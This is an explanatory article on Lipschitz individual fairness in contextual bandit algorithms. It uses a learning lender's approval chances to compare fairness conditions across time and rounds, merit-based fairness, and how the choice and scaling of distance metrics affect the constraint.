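# Lipschitz individual fairness in contextual bandits: giving similar people similar chances in lending and other allocation decisions

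## A lender that learns, and the condition placed on it

Lipschitz individual fairness requires automated decisions to give people who are alike for the purpose of the decision nearly equal chances of a favourable outcome. The more alike two people are, the closer their chances must be. Computer scientists first defined the condition for one-off classification. Later work applies it to contextual bandits, programs that decide case by case, get feedback only on the decisions they made, and improve as they go. A common example is a lender that adjusts its approvals as borrowers repay or default.

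Suppose such a lender condenses each applicant's file into a score between 0 and 1, and expects to earn 1,000 × (score − 0.6) dollars from a loan. Ana scores 0.601 and Ben 0.599, so the lender expects to gain a dollar on Ana and lose a dollar on Ben. If it maximises profit, it approves everyone like Ana and nobody like Ben. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair to motivate their work in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*. The two applicants have almost identical financial profiles but are certain to receive opposite decisions, only because a boundary runs between them. A two-dollar difference in the lender's expected profit determines which of them gets a loan.

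### The contextual bandit

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In the contextual version the gambler also gets some information before each play. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out a round in three steps:

1. The program observes a context, the recorded features of the case, written x.
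2. It picks an arm, meaning one of the available decisions.
3. It receives a reward, which depends on both the context and the arm.

For the lender, the context is the applicant's file, the arms are approve and decline, and the reward is the profit or loss. The program learns the reward only for the arm it chooses. The same scheme fits choosing a news headline for a website visitor or deciding whether to give a patient a treatment. Some papers use "arm" differently. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018), each arm is a person with their own context, and the program chooses among the people present in that round.

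Lending differs slightly from the standard scheme. When a lender approves someone, it finds out how the loan went and also knows that declining would have brought nothing, but when it declines someone, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, treat this as a separate problem, known in the older literature as "apple tasting", and warn that ignoring it can create feedback loops that amplify past bias and hide it. For example, if the lender's first guess at the cut-off is too high, it turns away the very people whose repayments would have shown the mistake.

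The program therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking the decision that looks worse to learn whether it is. The simplest method, called epsilon-greedy, picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the current best guess. With ε at 0.1 and two arms, Ana's chance of approval would be 0.95 and Ben's 0.05. This randomness does little for Ben, because the jump at the cut-off is only slightly smaller. Other exploration rules happen to be smoother. Under SoftMax, which Slivkins also describes, the chance of picking an arm rises along a curve with its predicted reward. But a single parameter sets how steep that curve is, and a lender that grew confident in its predictions would have good reason to make it steeper.

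A policy, written p(x), gives each context x a probability of the favourable decision. The reward gap is the expected reward of approving minus that of declining, 1,000 × (x − 0.6) dollars in the example, and the decision boundary is the set of contexts where the gap is zero. With one feature, the boundary is a point. If the gap is a weighted sum of features, the boundary is a line for two features and a plane for three. The expected reward of any policy equals what the lender would earn by declining everyone, plus the average over applicants of the reward gap times p(x). The best unconstrained policy therefore sets p(x) to 1 where the gap is positive and to 0 where it is negative. Departing from that policy near the boundary costs the lender little, because the gap there is small. For example, giving Ana and Ben an even chance each would cost the lender fifty cents per applicant.

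### Regret

Researchers judge a learning program by its regret, which is the total expected reward the best policy would have collected over T rounds minus what the program collected. Some regret is unavoidable because the program starts without information about the best policy, so the important measure is how fast regret grows as T increases. A program that never learns loses about the same amount on every decision, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

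To do better, the program has to carry over what it learns from one applicant to the next. A lender could keep a separate tally for every possible file, but with many features almost no file ever recurs, and Slivkins's bound for that approach grows with the square root of the number of distinct contexts. The usual remedy is to assume linear rewards, meaning that each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the applicant's features. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone, so every repaid loan helps the program estimate them. Under this assumption, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) proved in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* that a fairly simple algorithm keeps regret to about the square root of the product of T and the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on that square root in general.

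Regret that grows on the order of √T is therefore the usual standard for linear problems. If a lender's regret were exactly √T dollars, the lender would have lost $100 after 10,000 decisions and $1,000 after a million. The average loss per decision would have fallen from a cent to a tenth of a cent.

### Lipschitz functions and the fairness condition

A function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For example, f(x) = 3x is Lipschitz with L = 3, so changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3. The lender's cut-off rule is not Lipschitz for any L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 0.6 and two applicants on either side can be arbitrarily close together. For Ana and Ben alone, who are 0.002 apart, an L of 500 would permit the jump. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group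 fairness* (2026) notes that every model has some effective Lipschitz constant on a finite dataset. Smoothness therefore gives no protection in practice unless L is fixed in advance at a value low enough to constrain the model.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this property into a definition of fairness. They had credit in mind. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2010 that a tracking network was sorting website visitors into 66 groups, and that Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Their definition covers any number of possible decisions. A decision rule M assigns to each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the decisions, and the rule is fair if, for every pair of people x and x',

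D(M(x), M(x')) ≤ d(x, x').

On the right, d is the distance between the two people, which measures how different they are for the decision at hand. How to set this distance is the hardest practical question about the definition. On the left, D is the distance between their two distributions. Dwork and colleagues' first choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum, over all decisions, of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose a lender can offer a standard rate, offer a higher rate or decline, and gives one applicant probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and another 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the statistical distance is 0.1.

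With only two decisions the formula collapses. One applicant has probabilities p(x) and 1 − p(x), the other p(x') and 1 − p(x'). Both differences equal |p(x) − p(x')|, and half their sum is again |p(x) − p(x')|. Dwork and colleagues have no L in their inequality because they assume that someone has already scaled the distances, to near 0 for similar people and near 1 for very dissimilar ones. Xue and colleagues take an ordinary geometric distance between contexts and put the scaling into a separate number, which gives the form that suits a two-armed bandit:

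|p(x) − p(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x') for all x and x'.

L sets how strict the condition is, with smaller values being stricter. At L = 0 everyone must have the same chance, and as L goes to infinity the condition disappears. With L = 5, Ana's and Ben's chances may differ by at most 5 × 0.002 = 0.01, and the probability of approval can rise from 0 to 1 only over a score range of at least 0.2.

Dwork and colleagues also considered measuring D by ratios of probabilities, which is stricter. Chances of 0.001 and 0.011 differ by only 0.01, but the second is eleven times the first, which may matter more to someone hoping for a rare benefit. The ratio version ties the definition closely to differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Xue and colleagues use differences rather than ratios for bandits. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*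 (2026) still treats the Lipschitz condition as the canonical formulation of individual fairness.

Under the fairness condition, a lender that wants to approve some applicants and decline others must use a weighted lottery for at least some of those with scores in between. Suppose a policy used only the probabilities 0 and 1. Two applicants whose scores are 0.002 apart may have chances of approval that differ by at most 0.01, so this policy must give them the same decision. A chain of such neighbours runs from the lowest possible score to the highest, so everyone would get the same decision.

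A lender can also easily satisfy the condition with a bad policy, such as flipping a coin for every applicant or declining everyone. Dwork and colleagues therefore paired the condition with the objective of finding the policy that serves the decision-maker best among those that satisfy it. The same distance measure can be used with different objectives. In their example, two advertisers share a measure of creditworthiness, and both can satisfy the condition even though one wants customers with good credit and the other wants customers with poor credit.

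This changes what a bandit's regret should be measured against. The best fair policy usually earns less than the best unconstrained one, and that shortfall, the cost of fairness, recurs on every decision. Measured against the unconstrained policy, a fair lender's regret would keep growing in proportion to T however much it learned, so it would not measure how well the lender was learning. Xue and colleagues, like Gillen and colleagues before them, compare the learner with the best fair policy instead. Xue and colleagues also require the policy in use to satisfy the condition in every round, including the early ones when the lender knows almost nothing.

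### Chances before the draw

The definition constrains only probabilities. Xue and colleagues call the requirement *ex ante*, meaning that it applies before the draw, so two similar people may still get different decisions. If Ana's chance is 0.505 and Ben's is 0.495, and the lender draws for each separately, they get different decisions half the time. Decisions differ less often further from the cut-off, about 3% of the time at chances of 0.99 and 0.98.

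If Ben is declined and Ana is approved, he can still ask why. Under the cut-off rule, the answer was that nobody with his file could be approved, whereas under the fair policy it is that he had almost the same chance as she did and was unlucky. Whether that should satisfy him is debatable. How unfair it feels depends partly on how the draws for different people are related, which the definition doesn't specify. A lender could draw one random number each morning and approve everyone whose probability exceeds it. Each applicant's chance would be the same as before, but Ana and Ben would get different answers on only one day in a hundred.

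### Group and individual fairness

Most research on fair algorithms concerns group fairness, which compares averages. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups such as races or sexes. Equalised odds requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. Regulators and auditors can compute these rates from records without measuring how similar two people are, and Gillen and colleagues think this is a large part of why group definitions dominate. But equal averages guarantee little to any individual. A lender could approve fifty of a hundred applicants in each of two groups, choosing the strongest fifty from one and the weakest fifty from the other, and still satisfy demographic parity exactly. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a way to build a case for later discrimination, since the second group's loans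 will go badly.

The Lipschitz condition would block that manoeuvre, provided the distance measure treats the strong applicants in the two groups as alike. But it does not guarantee equal approval rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that the gap in approval rates between two groups is at most the "earthmover" distance between them, which is roughly the average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other. Two groups with the same distribution of scores must therefore have the same approval rate. If every member of one group scores 0.1 lower than a counterpart in the other, then with L = 5, which multiplies the bound by five, the rates can differ by up to 50 percentage points.

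Adding the missing parity between groups can conflict with individual fairness. If a lender sets the cut-off at 0.60 for one group and 0.55 for the other, two people from different groups who both score 0.57 get opposite decisions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review methods that try to balance the two aims and conclude that neither is sufficient alone. They worry that if scores already reflect past discrimination, treating people with similar scores similarly will preserve it, which is a serious concern for lending.

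### Lipschitz rewards and Lipschitz policies

"Lipschitz bandits" are a different subject, despite the similar name. *Lipschitz Bandits* (2014) studies problems where the expected reward is a Lipschitz function of the arm, as when a seller chooses a price and nearby prices bring in similar revenue. Slivkins gives the contextual version, in which applicants with similar files have similar expected rewards. In both cases, smoothness is an assumption about the world that lets the program learn about one case from its neighbours.

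Lipschitz fairness restricts the policy, whether or not the rewards are smooth. The lender in the example has smooth rewards, since its expected profit rises by ten dollars for each hundredth of a point on the score, but its most profitable policy still jumps from 0 to 1. If the state guaranteed loans only to people below a certain income, the lender's expected profit would drop suddenly at that income, and an algorithm that relied on smooth rewards would lose its theoretical guarantee there. The lender would still have to give people just above the limit nearly the same chance of a loan as people just below it.

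## Deciding which people must be compared with which

The fairness condition limits the difference between two people's chances, so someone has to decide which pairs of people it covers. This decision is easy for a classifier that is trained once, because everybody faces the same rule. But a lender that learns keeps changing its rule, so people who apply at different times face different versions.

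Suppose Carla applies for a loan in January and the bank approves her with probability 0.3. By June the bank has seen more repayments, and it approves Dan, whose file is identical to hers, with probability 0.6. The distance between them is zero, so the bank has violated the fairness condition for any value of L, but only if the condition covers this pair. Researchers have used four different rules for which pairs it covers.

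### People who apply in the same round

Gillen and colleagues, whose arms are the applicants themselves, compare only people whom the program sees together. If applicants with contexts x₁ to x_k arrive in a round and the program picks applicant i with probability π_i, the condition is

|π_i − π_j| ≤ d(x_i, x_j) for every two applicants i and j in the same round,

where the distance d already includes the scaling, as in Dwork and colleagues' original inequality. Carla and Dan never share a round, so the bank may give them 0.3 and 0.6. If somebody with Carla's file had applied alongside her in January, the bank would have had to give both of them the same chance.

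Comparing only applicants in the same round protects people in the comparison they are most likely to notice. It suits a single prize, such as one scholarship or one vacancy. But because the program picks exactly one person, the probabilities in a round add up to one, and an applicant's chance depends on who else applies. If everyone in a round has an identical file, each person's chance is a half when there are two applicants and a tenth when there are ten. Applicants with the same file can therefore have very different chances in two rounds, even if the program has learned nothing in between.

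Gillen and colleagues also let the program choose any number of applicants per round, which they consider more natural for a bank that wants to make every profitable loan. This removes the dependence on rivals, but the condition does not constrain a round with only one applicant, because there is no pair to compare. A bank that answers each application as it arrives therefore complies automatically, while one that decides in monthly batches has to compare everyone in the batch.

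Gillen and colleagues give two reasons for not extending the condition across rounds. First, they want the program to improve with time, and a condition across rounds would hold it to choices it made before it had any information about the distance measure, which in their setting it has to learn from reports of violations. Second, they write that it is easy to construct cases in which, under such a condition, no program can keep both its regret and its number of violations growing more slowly than the number of rounds. They give no proof of this, but a small example makes it plausible.

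Suppose every applicant has the same file, and the bank doesn't know whether lending to such people earns or loses an average of $100 per loan. The best fair policy approves everyone if the loans are profitable and nobody if they aren't. The bank approves its first applicant with some probability p. If the fairness condition covers pairs from different rounds, every later applicant must also get p, because any other probability would violate the condition when compared with the first applicant's. The bank's regret, meaning its expected loss compared with the best fair policy, is 100 × (1 − p) dollars per applicant if the loans are profitable and 100 × p dollars if they aren't. Whatever p is, one of these is at least $50, so after 10,000 applicants the regret is at least $500,000 in the worse case. A bank that breaks the condition in only a shrinking share of rounds still uses p in nearly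 all of them, so its regret still grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

### Everyone who could apply under the policy in force

Xue and colleagues apply the condition to every possible person, so |p(x) − p(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x') must hold for every pair of contexts x and x' under whatever policy is in use.

The condition covers context x' even if nobody with that context ever applies. Suppose L = 5 and Carla and Dan both have a score of 0.58, which gets a chance of 0.3 in January and 0.6 in June. Anyone within 0.02 of that score must then have a chance between 0.2 and 0.4 in January, and between 0.5 and 0.7 in June. The rise from 0.3 to 0.6 does not violate the condition, because the January and June policies each satisfy it and no inequality connects them.

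Unlike the same-round condition, this one still constrains the bank when applicants come one at a time, because the bank must choose its policy before reading the file. In Xue and colleagues' setting, the policy for a round depends only on earlier rounds, so the bank must set a chance for every possible file before it knows whose file comes next. If it could choose the policy after reading the file, it could pick any chance it liked for Carla, draw a smooth curve through that point, and draw a new curve for the next applicant. Under the condition, if Carla had scored 0.59 that day, her chance would have to be within 0.05 of the one she had. An auditor who has the policy can check this without waiting for a similar applicant. Carla's chance also doesn't depend on who else applies.

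The condition removes abrupt jumps in chances between neighbouring scores, but it does not limit how much those chances can change from one policy to the next. A bank could use a chance of 0.3 in odd weeks and 0.6 in even weeks and comply every week. Xue and colleagues' method replaces its policy rarely, at most about twenty times in a million decisions, but a single replacement can change people's chances drastically. The method starts by giving everybody a chance of 0.5, and its first learned policy can then give zero to anyone far enough below the decision boundary. Two people with the same weak file could therefore apply a day apart and have chances of 0.5 and 0.

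### Today's applicant against earlier ones

Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, make time part of the condition. Applicants arrive one by one, and the program gives each a decision between 0 and 1, where higher is better for the applicant. The decision can be the size of a loan as a share of the maximum, or the probability of approval. Taking it as a probability, and writing p_t for the chance that the applicant in round t gets and x_t for that person's context, the two-sided version is

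|p_t − p_s| ≤ L · d(x_t, x_s) for every two rounds s and t.

Gupta and Kamble call this fairness-across-time. It forbids what the bank did with Carla and Dan, and it would equally forbid the reverse.

It also blocks learning, for the reason the $100 example illustrates. Gupta and Kamble prove this much more generally. They assume a limited number of kinds of applicant, known distances between them, and a list of possible models of how applicants repay, one of which is true. Suppose two models on the list each have a single best fair policy, and those policies differ. Then some kind of applicant should get one chance if the first model is true and a different chance if the second is. With some probability, the first person to apply is of that kind. Whatever chance the lender gives her is wrong under at least one of the models, and every later applicant of her kind must get the same chance.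 Over a long enough period, the regret under the worse model is at least a fixed amount per round.

Gupta and Kamble also consider loosening the condition over time by letting L grow with the gap between s and t. The condition stays just as strict for people with identical files, because the distance between them is zero, so multiplying it by a larger L changes nothing.

A lender that knew the true model would not have this trouble, because it could use the best fair policy from the first day. Gupta and Kamble show that over a long period, no program subject to their time-based conditions can beat that policy by more than a fixed total. Over a short period, a program can beat it, because the conditions cover only people who arrive. In their example, one applicant in twelve is a defaulter, and the best policy for the whole population must give defaulters a decision of 0.5 in order to give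 everyone else a 1. A lender that expects only one applicant can give a defaulter a 0, because there will be nobody to compare that person with.

The one-sided version, fairness-in-hindsight, keeps only half of the inequality:

p_t ≥ p_s − L · d(x_t, x_s) for every earlier round s.

Dan's chance must be at least as high as Carla's was, minus an allowance for any difference between them, but Carla has no claim to the chance that Dan gets later. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 is therefore acceptable, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is not. Each decision sets a floor for similar people who come afterwards, so chances for identical files can never fall. If Dan gets 0.6 in June and L is 5, someone who applies in July with a score 0.02 away from his must get at least 0.5.

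The argument for this asymmetry is that unequal treatment is a grievance for whoever got the worse deal, and when the bank decided on Carla's application, she couldn't have pointed to anyone similar who had done better. Gupta and Kamble compare this to legal precedent, where a ruling governs later cases but seldom reopens earlier ones, and to shoppers, who judge today's price by past prices. They reject the simpler approach of treating time as another feature, which would count people as less alike the further apart in time they apply. A bank could then give a good deal to a member of one group, refuse a similar member of another group some months later, and justify the difference by the time between the two applications.

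Carla may not find this persuasive when she hears about Dan, because the condition makes early applicants bear the whole burden of the bank's ignorance. A borrower can apply again, but a convict who got a long sentence because the court was still learning has no such remedy.

### How a lender can learn when chances may only rise

Because the one-sided condition allows increases, a lender can start low and become more generous once it knows more. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, does this in three steps:

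1. Give every applicant the same small chance ε, whatever is in the file.
2. After each outcome, compare how probable the outcomes so far are under each model on the list. Continue until one model has beaten every rival by a factor of T, the total number of rounds.
3. From then on, use the best fair policy for that model among the policies that give nobody less than ε.

Nobody's chance ever falls below what a similar person had earlier, because everyone has a chance of ε during the exploration, and the final policy gives everyone at least ε and itself satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The high threshold in the second step keeps the probability of settling on a wrong model to about 1/T, so such mistakes add only a constant to the expected regret.

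Choosing ε is difficult. Raising it increases regret because people whom the bank would rather decline permanently keep an ε chance of approval, which adds regret that grows like ε × T. Lowering it slows learning. When the decision is a probability of approval, the bank learns only from approved loans, and it makes one loan for every 1/ε applicants, so exploration lasts for something like (log T)/ε rounds. The regret from these two sources roughly balances when ε is 1/√T, and total regret is then about √T times log T. With 10,000 applicants, ε would be 0.01, so the bank would start by lending to about one applicant in a hundred.

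Gupta and Kamble's theorem also covers other kinds of decision. Suppose the information that a decision yields shrinks like ε^M as ε gets small. The right starting level is T^(−1/(M+1)), and regret grows like T^(M/(M+1)) log T. An approval lottery has M = 1. Varying the size of the loan instead of the chance of getting one may mean a larger M, because hardly anyone defaults on a tiny loan, so repayments are weak evidence of who would repay a large one. At M = 2, regret grows like T^(2/3) log T. At M = 0, where even the least generous decisions are fully informative, it grows only like log T. An approval lottery can also achieve log T regret if the best fair policy gives everybody at least some minimum chance under every model on the list, since the bank can explore at that minimum. Gupta and Kamble also construct cases in which no program that is fair in hindsight can achieve a smaller power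 of T than M/(M+1).

For a lender that decides by lottery, moving from the two-sided to the one-sided condition reduces regret from a constant fraction of T to roughly √T. The gain is large, but the analysis assumes that the relation between files and repayment never changes. If a recession in September makes people like Dan unprofitable, the bank still can't lower their chances below 0.6. It also can't reverse an increase it made by mistake. Gupta and Kamble mention an alternative by Heidari and Krause, who compare people in both directions but only if they arrive within a fixed number of periods of each other. With a three-month window, Carla and Dan would not be compared, but someone would have to justify choosing three months.

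The one-sided condition also rules out some learning methods that satisfy the Lipschitz condition in every round. For example, Xue and colleagues' method would fail it, because it first gives everyone a chance of one half and later lowers some people's chances to zero.

### The same idea applied to groups

The short list of possible models is a strong assumption. Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2025), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, do without it, but they compare groups of people instead of individuals. They were thinking partly of retail pricing, where companies that experiment with prices have faced lawsuits for price gouging. Each group i gets a decision x_{i,t} in round t, such as a salary, and higher is again better. The condition is

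x_{i,t} ≥ x_{j,s} − s(i, j) for all groups i and j and every round s up to t.

The slack s(i, j) is the most by which group i's decision may fall below group j's, and it corresponds to L · d for individuals. A group has no slack with respect to itself, so its own decision can never fall.

Salem and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that women and men in the same role must earn the same on average. Women's average pay in 2022 must then be at least as high as men's in 2020, but men's pay in 2020 need not match women's in 2022. A two-sided rule would fix both averages at the same amount permanently. With no link between rounds, a group of customers could see the price of a smartphone rise from one day to the next for no apparent reason.

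Under this condition, the program must look for the decision with the lowest cost while moving in one direction only, so it can't come back if it goes too far. It sees a noisy measurement of the cost of each decision it takes. Salem and colleagues' method tries two nearby decisions, the lower one first, and estimates the slope from the difference in cost. It then measures its next step from the lower decision, so that it stops short of the best point instead of passing it. As the slope flattens, the method brings the two trial decisions closer together so that it moves more carefully near the best point.

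With this approach, Salem and colleagues get regret of about √T, which matches, up to logarithmic factors, the best rate achievable without the fairness condition. This holds for smooth convex cost functions that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which roughly means the slope can't be gentle while the cost is far above its minimum. The drawback of dropping the list of models is that the condition doesn't cover differences inside a group, because everyone in it gets the same decision.

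### Comparison by merit

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, do away with the separate distance measure. An arm is again an applicant, one from each of k populations, and an applicant's merit is the expected reward from choosing that person. Each population has its own unknown function f_i, which turns an applicant's context into an expected reward. The program is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every two applicants i and j:

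π_i > π_j only if f_i(x_i) > f_j(x_j).

An applicant may have a better chance than a rival only if choosing that applicant really is worth more. Like Gillen and colleagues' condition, this one covers only people in the same round, so it allows a chance of 0.3 for Carla and 0.6 for Dan, who applied in different rounds. But nobody in Carla's round who was worth less to the bank may have had a chance above 0.3.

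A program that knew the functions f_i could comply simply by choosing the best applicant every time. While it is still learning, it can't favour anyone until it has evidence that the person is better. Joseph and colleagues first solve a simpler problem, in which the bank has sorted applicants into k classes and each class has a fixed average payoff. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each class, meaning a range that very probably contains the true average. Suppose that at some point the intervals are:

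- Class A: 0.70 to 0.80
- Class B: 0.62 to 0.72
- Class C: 0.55 to 0.64
- Class D: 0.40 to 0.50

The intervals for A and B overlap, so the two might be equally good, and the program has to give them the same chance. The same applies to B and C, whose intervals also overlap. A and C must therefore have the same chance, even though their intervals don't overlap and the program can already be confident that A is better. Joseph and colleagues call this chaining. D isn't connected to the others, so the program drops it for good and picks A, B or C with a chance of one third each. As evidence accumulates, the intervals shrink and some no longer overlap, so the program keeps only the classes still connected to the leader.

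This algorithm's regret is at most on the order of √(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)). Its average loss per round becomes small only once the number of rounds, T, is well above k³, whereas ordinary algorithms need a number of rounds proportional to k, the number of classes. Ignoring constants, that means 1,000 rounds instead of 10 for ten classes, and a million instead of 100 for a hundred classes.

Joseph and colleagues show that the delay is unavoidable by constructing a case in which the classes' payoffs are spaced about 1/(3k) apart. To tell whether two adjacent classes have equal payoffs, the program needs about k² observations of a class. Until then it has to choose among all k classes with equal probability, so collecting those observations takes about k³ rounds.

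With contexts, the delay depends heavily on the form of the rewards. For linear rewards, *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) achieves regret of about d√(k³T), where d is the number of features. This is worse than the best unconstrained rate by a factor of k√d. The 2016 paper gives a much worse case, in which a borrower repays exactly when several yes-or-no conditions all hold, such as having a degree and no previous default, and the program must discover which conditions matter. A fair program can then keep losing a constant amount per round for a number of rounds exponential in the number of features.

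Joseph and colleagues demand fairness in every round, while Gillen and colleagues try to keep the total number of violations low. The 2017 paper argues for the stricter standard on the grounds that a program required to be fair only in most rounds could always prefer less qualified white male lawyers to more qualified female scientists, as long as that comparison seldom came up.

### Merit and similarity forbid different things

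Merit fairness reduces the lender's profit only while it learns, because the most profitable policy satisfies it. A Lipschitz condition with an outside distance measure can reduce profit permanently. The two conditions also protect people from different things, and neither implies the other. Ana was worth a dollar to the lender, and Ben would have cost it a dollar. Once the lender is sure of that difference, merit fairness allows it to choose Ana over Ben every time. With L = 5, the Lipschitz condition forbids this, but it would let the lender give Ben a chance of 0.505 and Ana 0.495, which merit fairness rules out.

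Joseph and colleagues object to an outside distance measure because a third party has to design it, which means solving much of the original problem. Comparing people by expected reward avoids that step. Gillen and colleagues reply that using expected reward also ties fairness to whatever the decision-maker is trying to maximise. A university might want to favour applicants from a group that has suffered discrimination, even if it expects them to get somewhat lower marks. If marks are the reward, merit fairness forbids this, whereas a separate measure could allow it.

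Lending raises a similar problem. If late fees make a struggling borrower more profitable than a punctual one, the struggling borrower has more merit in this sense, so the bank must not give the punctual one a better chance. Merit fairness is therefore convincing only where the reward measures something people would accept as a reason for the decision.

The table applies each condition to two people with identical files, one applying in January and one in June.

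| Pairs covered | 0.3 in January, 0.6 in June | 0.6 in January, 0.3 in June | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the same round | Passes | Passes | No protection for people who apply alone |
| All possible applicants under the current policy | Passes | Passes | No limit on changes between policies |
| Any two applicants, whenever they apply | Fails | Fails | The lender can't correct early mistakes |
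| Each applicant and everyone earlier | Passes | Fails | Early applicants have no claim to later improvements |
| Better and worse applicants in the same round, by expected reward | Passes | Passes | Near-equals can get opposite decisions |

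## Choosing the measure of similarity

Every condition in the table except the one based on expected reward requires someone to supply a distance d(x, x'). So far the lender has had only a credit score, so the distance between two applicants was the difference between their scores. A real file holds income, debts, past defaults, length of employment and much else, and there is no obvious way to combine differences in all of these into one number.

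The measure of similarity should express how different two people are for the decision at hand. Dwork and colleagues would like it to capture the true difference, but expect that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and imagine that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They also note that institutions already use such measures. A lender that relies on credit scores treats two people with equal scores as alike, even if they differ in other ways.

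The distance between people has to meet only a few formal requirements. It can't be negative, it must be the same in both directions, and it must be zero between a person and themselves. It may also be zero between two different people, which means that their differences don't matter for the decision and they must get the same chance.

### The usual forms

Xue and colleagues put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and use an unweighted norm, which is a standard way of combining several differences into one. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.03 in income and 0.04 in debt. Three common norms give three distances:

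- The ℓ1 norm adds the differences, which gives 0.07.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest difference, 0.04.

With L = 5, the two applicants' chances may differ by up to 0.35, 0.25 or 0.20 respectively. For the same L, ℓ1 is therefore the most permissive.

An unweighted norm treats all features as equally important. A weighted norm multiplies each difference by a weight before combining them, and Xue and colleagues note that their framework also allows weighted norms. With a weight of 2 on debt and 0.5 on income, the ℓ1 distance becomes 0.08 + 0.015 = 0.095. A weight of zero removes a feature from the comparison.

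The Mahalanobis distance, ‖Ax − Ax'‖, multiplies each person's features by a matrix A and takes the straight-line distance between the results. The matrix can combine features as well as weight them. For example, if A replaces savings and debts with savings minus debts, someone with savings of 0.5 and debts of 0.3 is at distance zero from someone with savings of 0.4 and debts of 0.2. Gillen and colleagues explicitly allow matrices that put different people at distance zero. Researchers who want to learn a distance from examples often use this form because the squared distance is linear in the entries of AᵀA, and linear functions are comparatively easy to estimate.

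The choice of distance matters more in some tasks than in others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) measured individual fairness under several distances. The choice made little difference in a hiring task, but in fraud detection the results changed under the Bray–Curtis distance, which divides the total difference between two records by the total size of their entries.

### Scaling the distance

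Only the product L · d appears in the condition, so doubling every distance and halving L changes nothing. A lender with scores from 0 to 1 and L = 5 is under the same restriction as one with scores from 0 to 100 and L = 0.05. An outsider therefore cannot interpret a value of L until the lender also publishes the distance and its units. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) makes the related complaint that most research on Lipschitz fairness refines the distance but leaves vague how close two people must be to count as similar, which makes evaluations inconsistent.

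Rescaling a single feature changes who is similar to whom. Suppose a lender puts incomes on a 0-to-1 scale by dividing them by the highest income in its records, which is $10 million. Applicants earning $50,000 and $100,000 then differ by 0.005, and if their files are otherwise identical, L = 5 lets their chances differ by at most 0.025. If the top earner leaves and the highest remaining income is $500,000, the same two applicants differ by 0.1 and their chances may differ by up to 0.5, twenty times as much as before, although nothing about either applicant has changed.

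### How extra features loosen the condition

Under an unweighted norm, an extra feature can increase the distance between two people but never reduce it. If the Lipschitz constant L stays the same, adding features can only loosen the fairness condition, so a lender can weaken its own obligations by collecting more data about each applicant.

The danger is clearest with protected characteristics. Suppose the file records sex as 0 or 1, and a man and a woman have otherwise identical files. The distance between them is 1 under all three norms. With L = 0.5, the lender may give him a 75% chance of approval and her a 25% chance. With L at 1 or above, the lender could approve every man and decline every woman without violating the condition. The distance can be even larger for race. If the lender uses a separate yes-or-no feature for each race, two otherwise identical people of different races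 differ in two features, so their ℓ1 distance is 2.

The simplest remedy is to give the protected characteristic a weight of zero. The man and the woman are then at distance zero and must have the same chance. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a version of individual fairness that compares each person directly with a counterfactual copy who differs in the protected characteristic. They treat it as a special case of the Lipschitz condition.

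Setting the weight on sex or race to zero does not change the weight on other features that carry the same information, which Dwork and colleagues call redundant encodings. Their examples include redlining, the practice of denying financial services to particular neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or not white. If postcode counts towards the distance, two people with identical finances can be far apart because they live in different places, and the condition will permit them very different chances of getting a loan. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to ask why a difference in each feature should matter for the loan.

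Harmless features also weaken the condition if there are enough of them. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two randomly chosen people differ in it by a third on average, so with d independent features of this kind, the average ℓ1 distance is d/3. With twelve features the average is 4, and at L = 0.5 the permitted difference in chances is 2, twice the largest possible. The condition directly restricts only pairs whose distance is below 2, which are fewer than one in a hundred random pairs. With a single feature, the same L would restrict every pair, and the chances of two people at opposite ends of the scale could differ by at most 50 percentage points.

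The ℓ2 norm grows more slowly than ℓ1, roughly with the square root of the number of features, and the ℓ∞ norm never exceeds 1. A lender could also keep ℓ1 and divide the distance by the number of features, but with twelve features, each would count for a twelfth as much as it would alone. Two applicants with identical files, except that one has a spotless repayment record and the other the worst possible record, would be only 1/12 apart. With L = 0.5, their chances could differ by at most about four percentage points. Weighting each feature by its relevance avoids this problem but requires someone to choose the weights.

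Adding a feature can reduce a Mahalanobis distance. If two people's savings differ by 0.3 and savings are the only feature, the distance between them is 0.3. If their debts also differ by 0.3 in the same direction, and the matrix makes the distance depend only on savings minus debts, adding debts reduces the distance to zero.

### Asking people who is similar

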